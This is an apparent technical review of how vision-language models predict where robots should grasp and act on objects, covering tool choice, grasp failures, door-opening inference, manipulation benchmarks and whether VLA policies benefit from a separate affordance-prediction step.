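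Two of the competing methods, UAD and GEAL, received the correct tool in advance because they weren't designed for scenes with several objects, so their lower scores can't be due to choosing the wrong tool. UAD had trouble finding the right region when other objects hid part of the tool, and GEAL had the same trouble when an object had an unfamiliar use.

The methods that match appearances compared each object with one example of a conventional tool, such as a hammer for pounding. An object can look like the example without being able to do its job, and in one failure SD-DINO chose an unsuitable tool for this reason. MOKA, which like GROW2 uses a vision-language model to choose the tool, sometimes picked the wrong point on it. Deng and colleagues argue that GROW2 avoids this by asking the model to name a part instead of picking a point.

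Lifting was the hardest task for the competing methods. The robot had to insert a thin part of the tool into the target and raise it, so a small error on either object could make the attempt fail. GROW2 also did worse without the 3D reconstruction and multiple views. This suggests errors in locating parts, because removing those steps doesn't change how GPT-5.2 chooses the parts.

The success criteria differed in how closely they matched the real task. In the pouring test, a small object had to fall from the tool into the target. In the cutting test, a sufficiently sharp edge only had to intersect the target, so a plate could pass without cutting a slice of cake.

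Deng and colleagues compared GROW2 with MOKA on a real robot arm, using ten scenes per task and at least five candidate tools per scene. Both systems used the same movement rules. GROW2 did better overall, and its success rates were similar to those in simulation. With only ten scenes per task, one extra success changes a task's rate by ten percentage points.

In the 50 real trials, GROW2 failed most often because it chose an unsuitable tool or part. The researchers counted these two errors together, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.2 more often chose the wrong object or the wrong part of the right one. Other failures came from a reconstruction with the wrong size or shape, a bad mask for a correctly named part, or a poor grasp.

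GPT-5.2 worked well enough in GROW2 but scored 20% or less in Akbulut and colleagues' tests. The objects it had to choose from probably explain much of the difference. GROW2's simulated scenes contained randomly selected objects, many of which would be easy to rule out. Akbulut and colleagues' pulling task required a choice among long sticks that differed in weight and tip shape.

Deng and colleagues also built GROW2Bench, a set of 500 generated pictures covering ten tasks. Each picture contains a target, a suitable tool and four random objects. Ten robotics experts chose a tool and drew a box around the part of it that should act on the target, and SAM 3 converted the boxes into masks. The IoU score combines tool choice with location, because a perfect region on the wrong tool scores zero. A second score covering only cases where the model chose the right tool, as in *ToolDex*, would measure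 location separately.

### Hammers made of green plastic

A model may recognise a tool more by its materials, such as a wooden handle and metal head, than by its shape. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026), in *More Views, More Problems?*, tested this by comparing models' descriptions of real tools and 3D-printed replicas, which keep the shape but lose the usual texture and material. All the models described the replicas worse than the real tools.

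Additional views helped only when the descriptions were reliable. Qwen 2.5 VL described up to 70% of the real objects better from their best view than from above. For example, it identified metal tweezers that it had called tongs from above. But the researchers selected the best view by scoring the descriptions against the correct answer, which a robot wouldn't have. When GPT-4.1 combined the descriptions from all the views, it described a printed wing nut as a "Black three-blade boat propeller".

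The effect of material is hard to isolate because the two sets contain different objects. A companion paper, *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025), lists ten real objects and ten printed ones. Only the hammer, screwdriver and adjustable wrench appear in both sets. Six of the printed objects are nuts or bolts, while the real set includes pliers and a multimeter. A nut might be harder to identify from above, regardless of its material.

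The scores compare the wording of each description with a reference, so they also can't show whether a model would choose the right place to hold the object. On CIDEr, a measure based on shared words and phrases, Qwen 2.5 VL fell from 1.43 for real objects to 0.60 for printed ones. That gap is uncertain because each set had ten objects, with large differences between them. On ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, SmolVLM2 scored higher for the printed objects.

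A model that called the printed hammer a "green toy" could lose points even if it located the handle. A better test of whether material affects the grasp would be to print an exact copy of each real tool and ask the model where to hold each version.

### Two hands on one tray

Two-handed tasks add another link between predictions. Suppose a robot lifts a tray of weight W with one hand a distance a to the left of its centre of mass and the other a distance b to the right. To keep the tray level, the right hand must support

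F = W · a / (a + b)

If a is 20 cm and b is 5 cm, the right hand carries 80% of the weight. Moving that hand out to 20 cm would split the weight equally, so the best place for one hand depends on where the other one is.

*Task-Aware Bimanual Affordance Prediction via VLM-Guided Semantic-Geometric Reasoning* (Hahne, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) first uses GPT-5 to assign the left arm, right arm or both to each object. The software then draws a numbered grid over the object, with cells about the size of the gripper, and GPT-5 chooses where to hold it. When both arms hold one object, the software searches for a pair of stable grasps that keeps the grippers far enough apart.

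The researchers tested nine tasks on a real two-armed robot, with the objects in ten positions for each task. They also removed each of GPT-5's choices in turn. Without GPT-5's choice of arm, the system used the nearest arm and a rule based on the object's size. Without its choice of region, the system used the most stable grasp anywhere on the object. The table gives the percentage of grasps that matched a strategy a person had set.

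| Task | GPT-5 chooses both | Arms only | Regions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables | 100 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Pick up a pot | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Open a pot | 90 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Open a bottle | 90 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Pour from a bottle | 80 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Sweep with a hand broom | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Grasp a drill | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Hand over a tray | 90 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
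| Hand over a stool | 100 | 80 | 30 | 30 |

Choosing the region mattered most for opening and pouring, where a stable grasp could be in the wrong place. Choosing the arm mattered most for the broom and the drill, which Hahne and colleagues suggest are often most stable when held by the handle anyway. The size rule sometimes underestimated the pot's size and assigned one arm instead of two.

The prompt instructed GPT-5 to choose two cells on opposite sides whenever it used both arms on one object, so the results for the tray and stool don't show that it inferred the need for balance by itself. When the arms held different objects, as in stirring, the software selected each grasp separately.

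The percentages also measure agreement with the human strategy, not how often robots complete the task. A robot that swept well with its left arm would still be marked wrong if the annotator had specified the right. A robot could also hold a bottle and its cap exactly as specified and fail to unscrew the cap.

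## What goes wrong when a robot acts on a prediction?

A point in the middle of a drawer handle would count as correct on most pointing tests, but a robot given this point can still fail to open the drawer. The robot may misjudge the distance, turn its wrist the wrong way, stand out of reach or find the drawer locked.

### The right part, but a failed grasp

Tong and colleagues measured how often a robot chooses the right part and then fails to pick up the object. They ran OVAL-Grasp on a wheeled Fetch robot in 60 tabletop trials. The system marked the right part in 57 trials (95.0%), and the robot gripped that part and lifted the object in 47 (78.3%). Three of the 13 failures were therefore wrong-part errors, and the other ten happened after the system had marked the right part.

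Tong and colleagues blame OVAL-Grasp's failed grasps on the grasp planner, which sometimes proposed poor grasps or none at all. OVAL-Grasp found the right part in 57 trials and grasped it in 47 of them. ShapeGrasp, a rival system, found the right part in only 44 trials but grasped it in 40, which is a better rate. ShapeGrasp missed parts such as a jug's lid and a can's pull tab, which are probably also hard to grip. OVAL-Grasp's planner may therefore have had harder grasps to attempt because the system found more parts.

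A robot can fail more often at choosing the right object than at grasping it. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a robot made 70 attempts with each of several methods, and most failures came from matching the instruction to the wrong object. This happened most often with GPT-5.1, which tended to choose confidently even when it was very unclear which object was right.

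### Distance to the handle

If the depth reading at the chosen pixel is 2 cm too short, the fingers may close in front of the bar.

Depth cameras often give noisy readings, or none, for glass, clear plastic and polished metal. Failed grasps ended 16% of all trials in *UniManip* (2026), more than any other type of failure. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to the limits of estimating depth from a single view, especially for transparent and reflective objects.

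Polished steel handles could cause the same problem. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a robot succeeded in 39 of 40 trials across four latches, failing only on a latch whose reflective surface disrupted the depth readings. Averaging the readings over the whole handle helps if a few pixels are wrong, but not if reflections disrupt the readings along the entire bar.

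Robots that use a VLA can also misjudge distance. *LaST0* (2026) describes a case where the model didn't move a robotic hand far enough forward to grasp a drawer handle, so the pull failed.

### Angle, width and clearance

At the right distance, the gripper still has to fit around the part. If a long object of width w is turned by an angle φ relative to the gripper, and each finger is b wide, the gripper must open to at least

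opening = w / cos φ + b · tan φ

A box 6.5 cm wide fits in a gripper that opens to 8 cm and has fingers 2 cm wide. If the wrist is 25 degrees off, the gripper would need to open to 8.1 cm, so a finger would hit the box. The scoring in the comparison of UniRAP with RealVLG-R1 allowed errors of almost 30 degrees, so it would have accepted that angle.

The fingers also need empty space on both sides of the part. *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (2026) analyses failed attempts to pick objects out of a crowded bin with a robotic hand. In 36.1% of the failures, the hand reached for the seam between two touching objects and picked up either nothing or more than one object. In another 21.3%, it closed above the object or hit the bottom of the bin.

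A robot has to move some objects, such as a plate lying flat on a table, before it can grasp them. Failing to grasp was the most common error in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), and most of these failures involved objects that the robot had to move first.

### Slipping and swinging

Slipping was the most common failure in *Anchoring Attention in Clutter*, at 39.3%. It happened on smooth surfaces and when only some of the fingers had closed on the object. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) also shows an object slipping out of a gripper after the system had located it correctly.

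An object can also turn in the gripper without falling. Suppose a robot picks up a 0.5 kg hammer near the end of its handle, 20 cm from the centre of mass. The grip from the drawer example, with 20 newtons per finger and a friction coefficient of 0.4, can support more than three times the hammer's weight. But the weight also twists the handle with a torque of

0.5 × 9.8 × 0.2 = 0.98 newton-metres

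If the fingers have round pads with a radius r of 1 cm and press evenly, they can resist a torque of only (4/3)μNr, or about 0.11 newton-metres, so the head of the hammer would swing down. A grasp closer to the head would reduce the twist but make the hammer less useful for driving nails.

A model might guess that a hammer's head is heavy, but the robot has to lift an opaque carton to find out whether it is full, as in Akbulut and colleagues' tests.

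### A handle the arm can't reach

A robot on wheels also has to choose where to stand. In *Affordance-Guided Coarse-to-Fine Exploration for Base Placement in Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation*, Lin, Yeh and colleagues tested this choice with a simulated robot. The simulator supplied the position of the target object, such as a cabinet or dishwasher, so the robot didn't have to find it. In some versions, GPT-4o chose a point on the object, such as its handle, and a standard path planner (A* or RRT*) picked a place to stand at a fixed distance from that point.

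| How the system chose where to stand | Cabinet opened, out of 20 | Dishwasher opened, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the object's centre, A* | 5 | 5 |
| Distance from the object's centre, RRT* | 10 | 10 |
| Distance from the chosen point, A* | 10 | 9 |
| Distance from the chosen point, RRT* | 11 | 12 |
| Model's choice from the camera image (PIVOT) | 17 | 6 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 16 | 17 |

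With RRT*, aiming for the point GPT-4o chose added only one success with the cabinet and two with the dishwasher. Lin and colleagues explain that the robot often failed when it approached from the side, even if the point was near the handle. GPT-4o also sometimes chose a bad point, but that can't explain most of the failures, because their own method chose points in the same way and opened most of the doors.

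Their method first asks GPT-4o which side of the object to approach from and marks that direction on an overhead map. It then scores possible standing places x:

w(x) = w_geo(x)^α · w_sem(x)^(1−α)

The first factor, w_geo, is high when the distance to the handle suits the arm. The second, w_sem, is high near the places GPT-4o picks. The software gradually increases α, so it first searches on the correct side and then adjusts the distance. Without the map markings, the success rate across all five tasks fell from 85% to 48%. GPT-4o could evidently identify the correct side in the image but had trouble finding it on a map.

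Lin and colleagues note that the arm may still hit something on its way to the handle, since the method doesn't check the arm's path. A real mobile robot in *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026) planned its grasp, then moved its base to give the arm enough reach and clearance. It failed only once in its trials, when the arm couldn't reach the planned position.

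### Push, pull or slide?

After gripping a handle, a robot still has to know which way to move it. In *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2026), Buchanan, Röfer and colleagues used a cabinet whose four doors look identical when closed but open in different ways. The hinges and tracks are hidden, so nobody could reliably predict from a photograph how each door opens.

*Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey, gives the example of two toy blocks that may or may not be connected by a joint. One image is almost never enough to identify the joint without prior knowledge, and more images of the same motionless scene from other angles don't help. In *ArtReg* (2025), a robot distinguished a rigid object from an identical-looking jointed one by pushing the top and tracking which parts moved.

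A trial movement can settle the question for a door as well. Suppose a model estimates from a photograph that a door has a 70% chance of opening by pulling, 20% by pushing and 10% by sliding. The robot pulls gently and nothing moves. If a pull door would stick one time in ten, and the other doors would never move when pulled, the new probabilities are

- pull: 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.37 = 19%
- push: 0.2 / 0.37 = 54%
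- slide: 0.1 / 0.37 = 27%

where 0.37 is the sum of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.1. The robot should now try pushing.

If the door does move, the handle's path shows what kind of joint the door has. If the door turns on a hinge at distance r from the handle, the handle shifts sideways by about s²/(2r) after moving a short distance s. With a hinge 40 cm away, the shift is only 3 mm after the first 5 cm, but nearly 3 cm after 15 cm. The robot can therefore start with a straight pull, but must correct its path as the door opens.

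Buchanan and colleagues' robot works in a similar way. Before touching the door, a neural network predicts which way each point on it would move and how uncertain each prediction is. Parallel movements suggest a slide, and movements along arcs suggest a hinge. Once the robot is holding the door, sensors in its arm measure the hand's path and the force at the wrist. The software then looks for the joint that best fits all the evidence, which in simplified form means minimising

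Σᵢ rᵢ² / σᵢ²

Here rᵢ is the mismatch between measurement i and the proposed joint, and σᵢ is the measurement's uncertainty. A precise measurement from the arm can therefore outweigh an uncertain prediction from vision. The robot opened unfamiliar objects in 75% of real-world attempts. One of those objects was a sliding door that the previous version of the system couldn't open.

*FlowBotHD* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same ambiguity with a model that predicts several possible motions and uses earlier observations to choose among them.

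Locks are harder because a locked door resists in every direction. *AdaManip* (2025) simulates objects that open only after the robot has turned a key or knob or pressed a button. The robot has to try the door first and then operate another part, and on some objects it also has to find out which way to turn that part.

### Choosing a point and a movement

A robot can correct a wrong first guess, but a good first guess saves time and reduces the risk of damage. Zhao, Raval and colleagues (2025) tested in *ManipBench* whether models can choose both where to make contact and where to move next. They gave 12,617 multiple-choice questions to 33 models from ten families. The questions cover five groups of tasks: picking and placing objects, operating articulated objects, handling fabric and rope, using tools, and dynamic tasks such as shooting a ball.

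Most of the questions (9,180) use images from DROID and Bridge, two collections of real robot recordings. Software marks possible grasp points on the objects and draws a grid over the image. In the first type of question, each of the four options combines a grasp point with the grid squares where the movement starts and ends. In the second type, the model chooses a grasp point, then receives the correct one and chooses the final square, and it must get both choices right. Another 2,662 questions are about fabric, and 775 come from simulations, including one in which the robot closes a drawer.

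Excluding questions of the second type, models averaged 0.525 on picking and placing, 0.396 on articulated objects and 0.357 on dynamic tasks. Guessing would score 0.25. On the first type of question about articulated objects in DROID, people scored 0.990 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.909. Comparing the human score with the 0.396 average would make the best models look weaker than they are, because the average includes several very small models that did no better than guessing. The average also covers the simulated drawer, for which Zhao and colleagues give no human score.

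However, that high score is weak evidence that a model can predict movement. In the printed example, every option has a different grasp point, so a model that recognises the right point can ignore the squares. The second type of question tests the grasp point and the final square separately. The models often identified where to hold a microwave door, for example, but not where to move it. For articulated objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right point 87.6% of the time but the right final square only 40.7% of the time, compared with about 29% for random guessing. No model got both right more than 43.3% of the time, while people did so 94.0% of the time.

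Zhao and colleagues also tested eight of the models with a real robot arm. Each model chose the points and squares for seven tasks, with three attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts and GLM-4V-9B in two. The correlation between a model's benchmark accuracy and its success with the robot was 0.889, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

The seven tasks involved cubes, an apple and pieces of fabric, but no doors or drawers. Accuracy on the first type of articulated question had a correlation of 0.905 with success. Models that did well on those questions also tended to be good at moving cubes and cloth, but this doesn't show that they could open a microwave. For the second type, the correlation was 0.426, too weak to be statistically significant with eight models. The published total for InternVL2.5-26B is 8 successes, but its results on the seven tasks add up to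 11.

### Three ways to describe a movement

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEQA*, tested whether models understand the same robot actions at three levels of description:

- The high level gives the goal, such as "Close the microwave".
- The middle level describes the motion in words, such as moving along the X-axis and rotating clockwise around the Z-axis.
- The low level gives seven numbers for the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

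The 8,795 questions use images from real robots. The model either sees a starting image and an action and chooses the resulting image, or sees images from before and after and chooses the action. Of the 34 models, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 58.4%, compared with 95.6% for people.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.4% at the high level, 43.4% at the middle level and 61.5% at the low level. Bao and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is connecting words about motion, especially rotation, to 3D space.

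The design of the low-level questions may explain part of this pattern. Bao and colleagues made the wrong answers by altering the correct list of numbers, for example by reversing a direction or setting the largest movement to zero. The correct list therefore tends to have the most in common with the other options, so a model might identify it without using the images.

This shortcut isn't available when the options are images, and the low level's advantage almost disappears. For six models tested on DROID images from an external camera, the low-level average was 17 points above the middle-level average when the models chose an action, but less than one point above it when they chose an image. These results are good evidence that models have trouble with motion, but weaker evidence that words are harder for them than numbers.

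Better image recognition would correct only some of the errors. Bao and colleagues examined 150 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and attributed 59% of the high-level ones to misperceiving the scene. They attributed 44% of the low-level ones to misperception and the rest to faulty reasoning.

ManipBench and ActionEQA appear to have no published results for the models of late 2026. On a different set of questions, *Embodied-BenchForge* (September 2026) reports a smaller but still substantial gap between GPT-5.5, which scored 57.67, and people, who scored 85.89. Some smaller models answered a fair share of its questions correctly but completed almost none of its interactive tasks.

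### Planning the whole movement

*VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on complete movements. Each model receives three camera views of a simulated kitchen, an instruction and the robot's starting position. It then writes a sequence of gripper positions and orientations, and specifies when the gripper should open or close.

One program scores each stage of the task by how far the gripper is from where it should be:

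score = 100 · exp(−d/σ)

Here d is the distance from the target region and σ sets how quickly the score falls. A stage scores zero if the model hasn't completed the stages it depends on, so moving to the sink scores zero if the gripper never grasped the pan. A second program calculates how the arm's joints would have to move, then checks whether the arm can follow the plan and whether any part of the arm would hit something. In one example, the gripper put a bowl in the right place in a cabinet, but part of the arm would have passed through a shelf.

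Chen and colleagues report that the second program found serious failures that the first had missed. They also ran six of the models in a full simulation, and the models' ranking by success rate matched their ranking by VRBench score. The scores predicted results on individual tasks less reliably. When two models had different outcomes on the same task, the higher-scoring one did better in 62% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

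### Trying again

A second attempt helps only if the robot notices that the first failed and changes something, and OVAL-Grasp did neither. *CLASP* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) added both abilities to a simulated robot arm. After a failed grasp, a model called the Judger compares images taken before and after the attempt and describes what went wrong. The model that proposes grasps then uses this feedback. A separate rule can shift the grasp, for example towards the object's centre.

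| System | Successful picks |
|---|---|
| Grasp model alone | 59.3% |
| With the Judger | 61.3% |
| With the Judger and an object detector | 64.0% |
| With the Judger, detector and shifting rule | 80.0% |
| Full system after further training | 87.0% |

The Judger's feedback alone added only two percentage points, while the shifting rule added 16. Moving the grasp in a sensible direction was apparently more useful than describing the failure.

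Allowing more attempts didn't help much either. In another test, raising the limit from one attempt to three increased the average success rate from 59.7% to 65.0%. If each attempt had an independent 59.7% chance of success, the robot would succeed within three attempts 93% of the time, so it probably kept repeating the same mistake. This comparison is uncertain because Ling and colleagues define the success rate as successful grasps divided by attempts. If every retry counts as an attempt, the robot eventually picked up more than 65.0% of the objects.

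Before the further training, the full system picked up a toy duck every time, but a hammer only 20% of the time and a spatula 30%. Ling and colleagues explain that such objects are relatively heavy or need a precise grip. They show the system working on a real arm but don't report a success rate.

Noticing a failure is also difficult. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 systems on images from 2,197 robot attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The systems did better when an object's movement made success obvious, but scored close to guessing when success depended on fine contact, such as whether a finger was touching a part. A robot can avoid some of these errors by measuring the force on its gripper.

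### What a better image model could fix

A better image model would help most when the robot chooses the wrong object or part. It could have prevented many of GPT-5.1's failures in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*. But in the OVAL-Grasp trials, perfect part selection would have prevented at most three of the 13 failures, raising the success rate from 78.3% to 83.3% at best.

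A better model could also choose movements more accurately, since people given the same images did much better than models in ManipBench and ActionEQA. It might choose a better place for the robot to stand too, because a photograph usually shows which way a cabinet faces.

Distance is harder. A model can estimate depth from an ordinary photograph, but an error of one or two centimetres can make the robot miss a handle. The robot often needs a good depth sensor, or it can move forward until it touches something, as Gupta and colleagues' robot did. To judge weight, friction or whether something is locked, it needs to measure force or try the action. A better image model might make a better first guess about the four identical doors, but it couldn't reliably tell them apart.

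A robot can correct a slightly misplaced grasp or a wrong guess about how a door opens by trying again. But *UniManip* points out that retrying doesn't help when the system makes the same error every time or when a handle is out of reach. In the second case, the robot has to move its base or leave the cupboard closed.

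## Does a separate affordance step make robots more successful?

A robot's policy, the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements, can learn to open drawers from recordings of successful openings, without a separate step to mark the handle. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) work this way. Roboticists disagree about whether adding an affordance step makes such a policy more successful.

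*Afford-VLA* (2026) argues for adding a separate affordance step. In a standard vision-language-action model, the part of the network that produces movements has to infer the right region from features of the whole image. A predicted mask narrows the search to the relevant part, such as a drawer handle. After a failure, an engineer can also check the mask to see whether the robot was aiming at the wrong drawer. Earlier systems listed in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* already gave policies this kind of help. RoboGround, for example, supplies masks of the target object and the place to put it.

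In *AffordVLA*, Kong, Su and colleagues (2026) object that such masks depend on scarce labelled examples and that the detector's accuracy limits how well a policy using them can perform. The detector also takes time to run. They want the policy to learn about affordances during training so that it needs no mask afterwards. A stronger version of this position is that a policy trained on enough robot data learns where to act without any affordance training.

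### Four designs

Four systems from 2026 put the affordance step in different places.

| System | What it learns to predict | Affordance prediction during use | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffordanceVLA | The target's appearance, a contact heatmap, and the target's 3D shape and position | Inside the policy | 176 ms for the whole policy |
| AffordVLA | Visual features similar to those of an affordance model | None | 80 ms for the whole policy |
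| Affordance2Action | Masks of the parts to act on | In a separate model | 103 ms for the masks alone |
| VLAff | A contact heatmap, a hand pose and a path | In a model that plans the movement | Not reported |

*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds a section to the network of Pi0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The new section sits between the vision-language model and the part that produces movements. It predicts which object to use, where to touch it, and its shape and position in space. The movement part receives these predictions along with the usual features.

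Yu and colleagues first trained the new section on 8.8 million image examples. They then trained the whole policy on about 149,000 simulated robot recordings, and finally on recordings of the test tasks. Robot recordings don't come with affordance labels, so the team generated the labels with a chain of models. Claude Opus 4.5 split each instruction into single actions, Qwen3-VL named the part involved in each action, and other models marked the part and estimated its 3D shape.

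AffordVLA uses an affordance model only as a teacher. Qwen3-VL names the part, such as "hammer handle", and SAM 3's networks compute features that depend on that name. Kong and colleagues train the policy to produce similar features about two thirds of the way through its vision-language model. In simplified form, the training loss is

L = L_action − 0.5 · (1/N) Σᵢ cos(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Here L_action measures errors in the movements, xᵢ and zᵢ are the policy's and the teacher's features at image location i, and N is the number of locations. The loss falls as the two sets of features become more alike. The policy doesn't need the teacher after training, so it runs at its normal speed.

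Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance2Action*, kept the two jobs separate. They adapted SAM 3 to mark the part needed for an instruction such as "open the microwave oven", then froze it and trained a fairly small policy to use its output. One version paints the mask onto the camera image that the policy receives. The other, which they call implicit, gives the policy features from inside the mask. Both versions run the mask model whenever the policy plans its next movements, so "implicit" means something different here than in AffordVLA.

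*VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) needs no robot recordings because it extracts affordances from first-person videos recorded by people. Software found the moments of contact and marked where the fingertips overlapped the object. It estimated the hand's pose, painted the hand out of the picture, and then worked out the hand's path in 3D. The resulting dataset contains 204,000 episodes. For a new image and instruction, the model predicts a heatmap, a hand pose and a path, and software converts the hand pose into a gripper pose.

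### With and without the step

Affordance2Action provides the cleanest comparison. Liu and colleagues trained one policy on ordinary images and another on images with painted masks, using the same demonstrations (100 per task), image encoder and network for producing movements. They tested both on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks in which a robot puts a named grocery item in a basket, and on four tasks with a real arm.

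| Policy | LIBERO-Object, 500 trials | Real arm, 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 87.8% | 22 |
| Painted masks | 94.4% | 26 |
| Features from inside the mask | 92.8% | 25 |
| Painted heatmaps from UAD, a less accurate model | 74.4% | 16 |

The simulated gain of 6.6 percentage points from painted masks is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials, although another training run might give a different figure. With the real arm, the masks added one success at opening a microwave, two at stacking cubes, one at placing a cup and none at placing a phone on a stand. A 95% interval for the overall difference is roughly −11 to +31 percentage points, so the real trials alone aren't enough to establish a gain.

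LIBERO-Object results are also weak evidence that identifying parts helps, because a mask could help the robot find the ketchup even if it covered the whole bottle. The same is true of the drinks can and pen in the tests of RAGNet's grasping system.

Yu and colleagues trained a version of Pi0 on the same simulated robot recordings as AffordanceVLA, but without the affordance section or its labels. On LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with apparently 50 trials per task, this version succeeded 92.4% of the time and AffordanceVLA 95.8%. On CALVIN, a simulated test of following up to five instructions in a row, the Pi0 version completed an average of 3.93 instructions over 1,000 trials, and AffordanceVLA completed 4.33.

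Both models in this comparison had the same robot data, but AffordanceVLA also had the 8.8 million image examples and a larger network. The original Pi0 scored 94.4% on LIBERO, so the extra robot recordings seem to have made the comparison version slightly worse. AffordanceVLA beat the original by only 1.4 points.

Another of their checks shows that the extra labels alone didn't produce the gain. They kept the data, labels and affordance losses the same, but stopped the three kinds of prediction from exchanging information inside the network. Scores fell to 90.3% on LIBERO and 3.89 on CALVIN, slightly below the version with no affordance training.

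AffordanceVLA's gains on a real Franka arm look much larger. Over 15 trials per task, it averaged 88.3% success on eight basic tasks, such as closing a microwave, compared with 70.8% for Pi0. On harder tasks, it averaged 82.9% and Pi0 averaged 44.8%. Two tasks began with the same scene and differed only in the instruction. When told to close the drawer, AffordanceVLA did so in all 15 trials and Pi0 did so in six. When Pi0 had to press a toaster's button, it often closed its gripper as if to pick something up.

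Those results are good evidence that AffordanceVLA follows instructions better than Pi0. They are weaker evidence that the affordance step helps, because AffordanceVLA's advantage may come partly from the simulated recordings it was trained on. Yu and colleagues don't report real trials for the version of Pi0 trained on the same recordings.

Kong and colleagues isolated the effect of AffordVLA's affordance component by training the policy with and without the teacher. They used five two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin simulator, with 50 demonstrations and 100 trials per task in each setting. They report that the teacher raised success on multiple tasks, but they present the results as a chart and don't state the average gain. They also say the policy needed about 5,200 fewer training steps to reach 45% success with the teacher, out of a full run of 30,000.

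AffordVLA averaged a 61.2% success rate in RoboTwin's standard scenes, compared with 46.4% for the best competing policy and 31.6% for Pi0. The paper's introduction gives a lead of 20.5%, which doesn't match these figures. AffordVLA's vision-language model comes from Pi0.5, Pi0's successor, and the simulated comparison doesn't include plain Pi0.5, so some of the lead over Pi0 could come from the newer model. On the one tool-use task, hitting a block with a hammer, AffordVLA succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 77% for a policy called RDT.

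Oh and colleagues removed VLAff's outputs one at a time while a real robot learned to open a fridge by trial and error. They used the outputs to reward the robot for approaching the predicted contact point and following the predicted path. Without the heatmap, the robot never learned to open the fridge. Removing the hand pose mattered less, which the researchers attribute to the difference between hands and grippers. This shows, for one task, that knowing where to touch speeds up trial-and-error learning. It doesn't show that a trained policy needs a heatmap, and the researchers didn't compare VLAff with a policy that has no affordance step.

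### When the region is wrong

A separate affordance step can pass its errors on to the robot's policy, as happened with UAD. UAD's masks had an average IoU of 28.5 on 200 task instructions, while the masks from Liu and colleagues' own model averaged 55.4. Painting UAD's regions onto the images lowered the policy's success with the ketchup from 88% to 42% and with the milk from 92% to 52%, but raised it with the salad dressing from 92% to 100%.

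Accurate masks may not be enough either. Kong and colleagues gave Pi0.5 their teacher's masks as an extra image and ran 15 trials on each of eight real tasks, including pouring water and cutting a banana. The masks helped when the robot put a marker in a pen holder on a cluttered table, but Pi0.5 did better without them on most tasks. AffordVLA did best overall. The teacher had scored well on AGD20K without training on it, so unusually bad masks are not the obvious explanation.

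Kong and colleagues suggest that the extra image disrupts a model that learned from ordinary images. That could also explain why painted masks helped in Affordance2Action, whose policy learned to use them from the start. Pi0.5 had far more prior training to disrupt and only 50 demonstrations per task to help it adjust.

A policy can also learn to tolerate prediction errors. Yu and colleagues added small random changes to AffordanceVLA's predictions during training so that the part that controls movement wouldn't rely on them completely. This raised the success rate from 61.3% to 62.9% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions.

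The connection between the affordance section and the rest of the network matters more. When Yu and colleagues froze AffordanceVLA's affordance section after training it on images, success on LIBERO fell to 67.1%. They conclude that affordance predictions must keep adapting while the policy learns to move. But the mask model in Affordance2Action helped even though it was frozen. One difference is that Affordance2Action's policy receives the painted mask as an ordinary picture, while AffordanceVLA's movement section has to work from another network's internal features.

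Evidence also conflicts on whether affordance training should change the vision-language model itself. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that it protects the model's ability to follow instructions, which training on movements alone may erode. *Wiring Matters* (2026) found the opposite effect in a different VLA. Its affordance section helped only when errors in the affordance predictions were not used to update the vision-language model. When they were, success on tasks defined by a goal fell from above 90% to 62%, lower than the policy achieved with no affordance section.

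None of the four main studies tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the predicted regions. Painted masks could plausibly help, because the policy receives the same picture that an engineer can inspect. In AffordanceVLA, the movement section uses internal features and the heatmap is a separate readout of them, so the heatmap could mark the toaster's button correctly while the arm moved somewhere else. AffordVLA produces no mask during use, which makes it faster but leaves engineers without a mask to inspect.

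### The cost in time

In Kong and colleagues' tests, plain Pi0.5 took 80.2 ms to produce its next movements and AffordVLA took 80.4 ms, but Pi0.5 with masks took 206.9 ms. A gripper moving at 10 cm per second travels about 2 cm in the 206.9 ms, so the camera image may be out of date by the time the robot acts on it.

Whether this matters depends on how often the robot needs a new plan. These policies plan several small movements at a time. AffordanceVLA takes 176 ms to produce a plan and carries out five movements before planning again. If the arm performs 15 movements per second, the rate in its training recordings, those five take a third of a second, so the robot could prepare the next plan while still moving. That is probably fast enough for opening a drawer, but not for catching something that slips.

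AffordanceVLA's 176 ms also isn't comparable with AffordVLA's 80 ms, because the two models ran on different graphics cards. Yu and colleagues don't report Pi0's time on their card, so we don't know how much delay the affordance section alone adds.

### Several correct handles

If there are three mugs on a table and the instruction is to pick up a mug, there are three correct handles. Liu and colleagues built A2A-Bench to allow for several correct regions in a scene. A region counts as correct if touching it would advance the task and it looks reachable in the picture, even if a particular robot could not reach it. Of the first 5,000 scenes that they labelled automatically and had people check, 77.2% contained at least two correct regions.

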